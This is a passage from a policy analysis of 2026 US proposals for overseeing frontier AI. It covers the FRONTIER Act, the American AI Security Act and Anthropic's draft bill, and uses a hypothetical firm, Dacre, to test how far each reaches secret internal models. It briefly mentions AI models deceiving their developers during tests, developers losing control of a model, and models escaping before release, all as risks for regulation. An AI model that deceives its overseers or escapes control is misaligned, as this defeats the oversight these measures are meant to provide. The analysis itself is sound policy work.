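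Regulation could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. Labeling a project as research would have little effect on whether the rules apply, because the company has spent the same money either way. The rules could also cover dangers that don't come from a particular model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system.

A spending trigger can miss a smaller company with one powerful model. At the rates used earlier for an Nvidia H100 chip, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. A company could pay for seven such runs before spending $1 billion. Legislators can avoid some of these gaps by using both triggers and covering any company that meets either one.

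### The June order and the September accord

The two national measures already in place are voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a framework that lets developers give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or approval. The framework is still secret, so outsiders cannot check which models it covers or what the reviewers examine.

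On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These promises could improve how the companies supervise their unreleased models, but no court can enforce them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed of the pending bills in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines several of the designs. It applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or has started to, and its duties grow with the size of the company:

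- **All frontier developers** must report safety incidents and publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model.
- **Large developers** must also publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. They qualify if they have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years.
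- **Very large developers** must also pay a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, including those for internal use. They need more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period.

Under the bill, a large developer would have to file a statement of its identity, owners and contacts before developing or operating a frontier model. This is a notice rather than a licence, because officials would have no power to reject a complete statement. A developer that failed to file would face a penalty of $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

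The bill would also close a gap in California's incident rules. A developer would have 72 hours, as in New York, to report any unauthorised access to its weights or loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone was hurt.

The most important power is in section 8, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment, then a final order for 90 days, renewable on fresh evidence. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

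An order would also cover modified versions of the suspended model and later models trained largely on its outputs. This partly addresses the concern that a fast developer could replace a restricted model before the restriction mattered. But a successor that used only a design the suspended model had discovered would apparently fall outside the order until the Secretary named it.

The Secretary can use this power only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of harm on the scale that California's law also calls catastrophic. A model that was slowly becoming more dangerous might not qualify. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal activity, so a developer whose secret model served an intelligence agency might have some protection.

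Officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A dangerous ability that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 in two years, and models with that ability would then start to fall below the law's threshold. Raising the threshold makes sense if frontier models keep growing and older ones prove harmless, but officials would need a new act of Congress to lower it if dangerous abilities came to require less compute.

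Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far. He approves of leaving the technical standards to licensed verifiers, because Congress could not update them quickly enough. The drawback is that developers would pay the verifiers that judge them. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest, but it would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

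Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Trahan started to rewrite the bill after the midterms, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

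### The other proposals

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require review before release. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model and information about its training. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

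Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe. Stan (2026) relays these terms from Reuters in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* and notes that by mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests.

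Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill among members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and submit to regular outside review. The government could halt a model's release or use only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a catastrophic risk in the near future.

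| Measure | Trigger | Unreleased models | Research exception | Power to stop | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | A developer volunteers a covered model | Only if volunteered | Not needed, because nobody has to take part | None | No preemption reported |
| September accord | A company signs | Possibly, through internal controls | Not needed, because nobody has to take part | None | No preemption reported |
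| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies | Yes | None, but outside access mainly for development or evaluation is not deployment | Commerce Department, in an emergency | Overrides state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incidents |
| American AI Security Act | Release, or deployment after a major change | Only those approaching release | None reported | NSA recommendations bind, if the review is on time | No preemption reported |
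| Senate draft | The most advanced models | Unclear | No published text by mid-September | Government could block release | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models, plus high revenue or research spending | Yes, through developer reviews and halts on use | None reported | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Overrides some state laws |

A narrower proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would give the federal government a closer look at how companies use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). It appeared in October, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was still working out the government's relationship with developers.

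### Would they reach a secret research model?

Suppose that Dacre, the hypothetical Californian company that spent a year using a model only to automate its own research, never sells the model and describes the whole project as safety research.

The FRONTIER Act would apply to Dacre as a large developer. Dacre would have to file its statement, report every quarter on the risks from internal use and let an auditor compare its conduct with its safety framework. The Secretary could suspend the model in an emergency. Calling the work "safety research" would hardly help Dacre, because the bill has no general exemption for research. The label could matter if the model deceived Dacre, because deception during a test designed to produce it does not count as an incident.

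Dacre might argue that the bill covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". That argument is weak because its staff in San Francisco, New York and Dublin all use the model, especially since the bill mentions internal use so often. The public would still learn little, because the quarterly summaries are confidential and the transparency report would never be due.

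Safe Superintelligence, which has no products, could spend several billion dollars and still not count as a large developer, because the bill requires revenue as well as spending. It would have to report incidents and obey emergency orders, but not publish a framework, hire an auditor or describe its internal use of its models. The bill does not define revenue, so lawyers could dispute whether interest on investors' money counts.

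Anthropic's proposal does better on this point. The framework behind its draft would cover a company that trains very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A laboratory with no customers could therefore be covered if it spent enough. Dacre would probably qualify. A judge could stop it from using the model, but only on evidence of a danger that met the draft's high standard.

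The American AI Security Act would probably not cover Dacre, because the NSA's review starts only when a company prepares to release a model. For the same reason, the Senate draft's power to block releases, as reported, would not cover it either, although the negotiators could write the draft's duty of care broadly enough to include internal use. The June order and the accord would apply to Dacre only if it chose to take part.

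The Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal and Trahan's rewrite are aimed at the kind of work Dacre does. Both would give officials more information about automated research, and so far as the reports show, neither requires a sale to apply. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop Dacre only if Dacre's model met the definition of superintelligence and the ban covered development as well as release.

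Any of these bills that Congress does not pass will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Federal preemption of state laws

For now, the main American laws that cover internal use are state laws, so a federal law that overrides them could reduce oversight of unreleased models even if it added new duties elsewhere. Congress has tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 telling the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous.

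In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a compromise in their discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, but left them free to regulate how people use them. Trade groups for the software industry supported the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, among the organisations that objected to its preemption clause. The compromise would have taken from the states the rules that apply before a model is released.

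The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive, since it is not on the bill's list of subjects.

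The bill's dates could also leave a gap. The bill gives large developers at least a year after enactment to write their federal safety frameworks and hire auditors, but sets no similar delay for preemption. If courts applied preemption to existing laws, as the sponsors intend, California might have to stop enforcing its framework rules immediately. A clause keeping state laws in force until the federal duties began would prevent this.

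There is a good argument for one national law. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that states could measure training compute differently, so the same model could be covered in one state but not another. Companies would then spend money on legal questions that did nothing for safety, and a small state could in effect set policy for the country. These reasons favour a single definition and a single place to report, but they do not require Congress to bar states from setting stricter rules. Trahan's rewrite would reportedly override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

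### The ban on blinding lasers

Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before armies came to rely on it. In October 1995 they adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The protocol took effect in 1998, and more than 100 states have joined. No government is known to have used such a weapon in war since.

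Delegates knew something about the technology when they agreed to the ban. Several countries had worked on such lasers, and a Chinese company had offered one for sale earlier in 1995. The International Committee of the Red Cross had spent years bringing together doctors, lawyers and weapons experts to establish what the lasers would do to people. Delegates could therefore discuss a known injury before any army had bought the weapons in large numbers.

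Several other conditions helped bring about the ban. Soldiers feared blindness, and their governments could expect a cheap, portable laser to spread to their enemies. The United States, which had resisted a ban, changed its policy in September 1995 and cancelled one of its laser programmes the next month. The protocol also put few limits on armed forces, because it allows lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, and does not cover blindness that results incidentally from their legitimate use.

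These conditions are mostly missing for frontier AI. A blinding laser has one main purpose, and armies had other ways to fight, whereas a frontier model has thousands of uses and its developer may see no substitute. A narrow ban might come closer to meeting the conditions. Legislators could, for instance, ban training a model specifically to design pathogens, which few legitimate businesses would need to do.

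The protocol would also fail Dacre's test. It prohibits the use and transfer of blinding lasers, not their development or possession, and it has no inspectors, so a government could keep one in a laboratory without breaking the rule. That omission matters little for a laser, because it blinds nobody until someone fires it, and the victims would then be evidence of a violation. But an AI model can escape or be stolen while its developer is still testing it. The protocol's success is therefore better evidence that countries can agree on a limit early than that such a limit would work against secret development.

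### The case against acting early

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made the best-known case against pre-emptive regulation in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should first have to show that serious harm is likely. In his view, governments that make policy around the worst imaginable outcome also prevent the best ones, and nobody notices the inventions that never appeared. He thinks most problems can be dealt with once they arise, because people adapt and courts can compensate victims. His main example is the internet, which American officials regulated lightly in the 1990s.

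Thierer's principle makes an exception for serious harm, so the dispute over frontier AI is largely about the burden of proof. An outsider cannot show that a hidden model is dangerous when the developer holds all the test results. A duty to report would supply that evidence without stopping anyone's work, so it fits his principle better than a licence does. Thierer could reply that reporting duties tend to grow, and that officials who receive alarming reports will soon want the power to act on them. The FRONTIER Act gives that reply some support, since it combines reports with emergency orders.

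Early rules can also target the wrong danger, as o1 showed for SB 1047's threshold. A law that required particular tests might have locked in the methods of 2024. This objection is strong against detailed standards but weaker against duties such as reporting a theft of weights, because those reports would be useful whatever the model turned out to do.

Large companies may also shape early rules to suit themselves. A firm with hundreds of lawyers can handle an annual audit that would overwhelm a small rival, and Anthropic has written a draft law for its own industry. Supporters of the bills answer that the thresholds spare small firms. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin argued that tying the rules to research spending lets start-ups get on with building technology.

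That answer addresses the cost of compliance but not influence over the rules. Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to court before halting a model, which would protect the company from arbitrary decisions but also slow down justified ones. The draft would also cover companies without revenue, which may be good policy but would bring in potential rivals that other proposals exempt. Legislators can ask whether each clause would still make sense if a competitor had written it, without having to settle Anthropic's motive.

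The remaining objection is that strict rules would drive development abroad. A company can move a training run more easily than a factory, and a country that bans a model may lose both the industry and the ability to monitor it. But the largest American developers would have to leave behind investors, staff and data centres, and they would still want American customers. A law can also cover developers that move, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do by applying to anyone who operates in interstate or foreign commerce. The objection is more persuasive against a ban than against a quarterly report, which few companies would move abroad to avoid.

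### Building the state's capacity first

Governments could take a middle course and acquire the people, access and equipment to understand frontier models before they decide what to forbid. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is perhaps the main task of regulation for now. They want officials and the public to be able to recognise dangerous properties as they emerge, and they leave open how strict the later rules should be.

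Some of the proposed powers would have little effect without such capacity. Under the American AI Security Act, an overworked NSA could let a dangerous model through by missing its deadline. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations cannot replace the government because they lack the capacity and security clearances. The FRONTIER Act would rely on outside verifiers, but Commerce Department staff would still have to license them, read their reports and decide within days whether to suspend a model.

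Government capacity takes money as well as time to build. The June discussion draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is $100 million a year, about what Anthropic spent on compute every two days in the first half of 2026. The comparison exaggerates the office's disadvantage because it would not need to train frontier models, but it would have to compete with companies like Anthropic for staff.

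Developers could keep building while the government hired, and legislators who have funded a new office may feel that they have done enough. To limit the delay, a legislature could pass the reporting duties at once, along with stronger powers that start on a fixed date unless legislators vote to postpone them. Officials would then spend the first year learning from real reports, including some on models that nobody outside the companies had used. This would work only if the early duties covered internal use, because even a skilled testing office could miss Dacre entirely if it saw models only before release.
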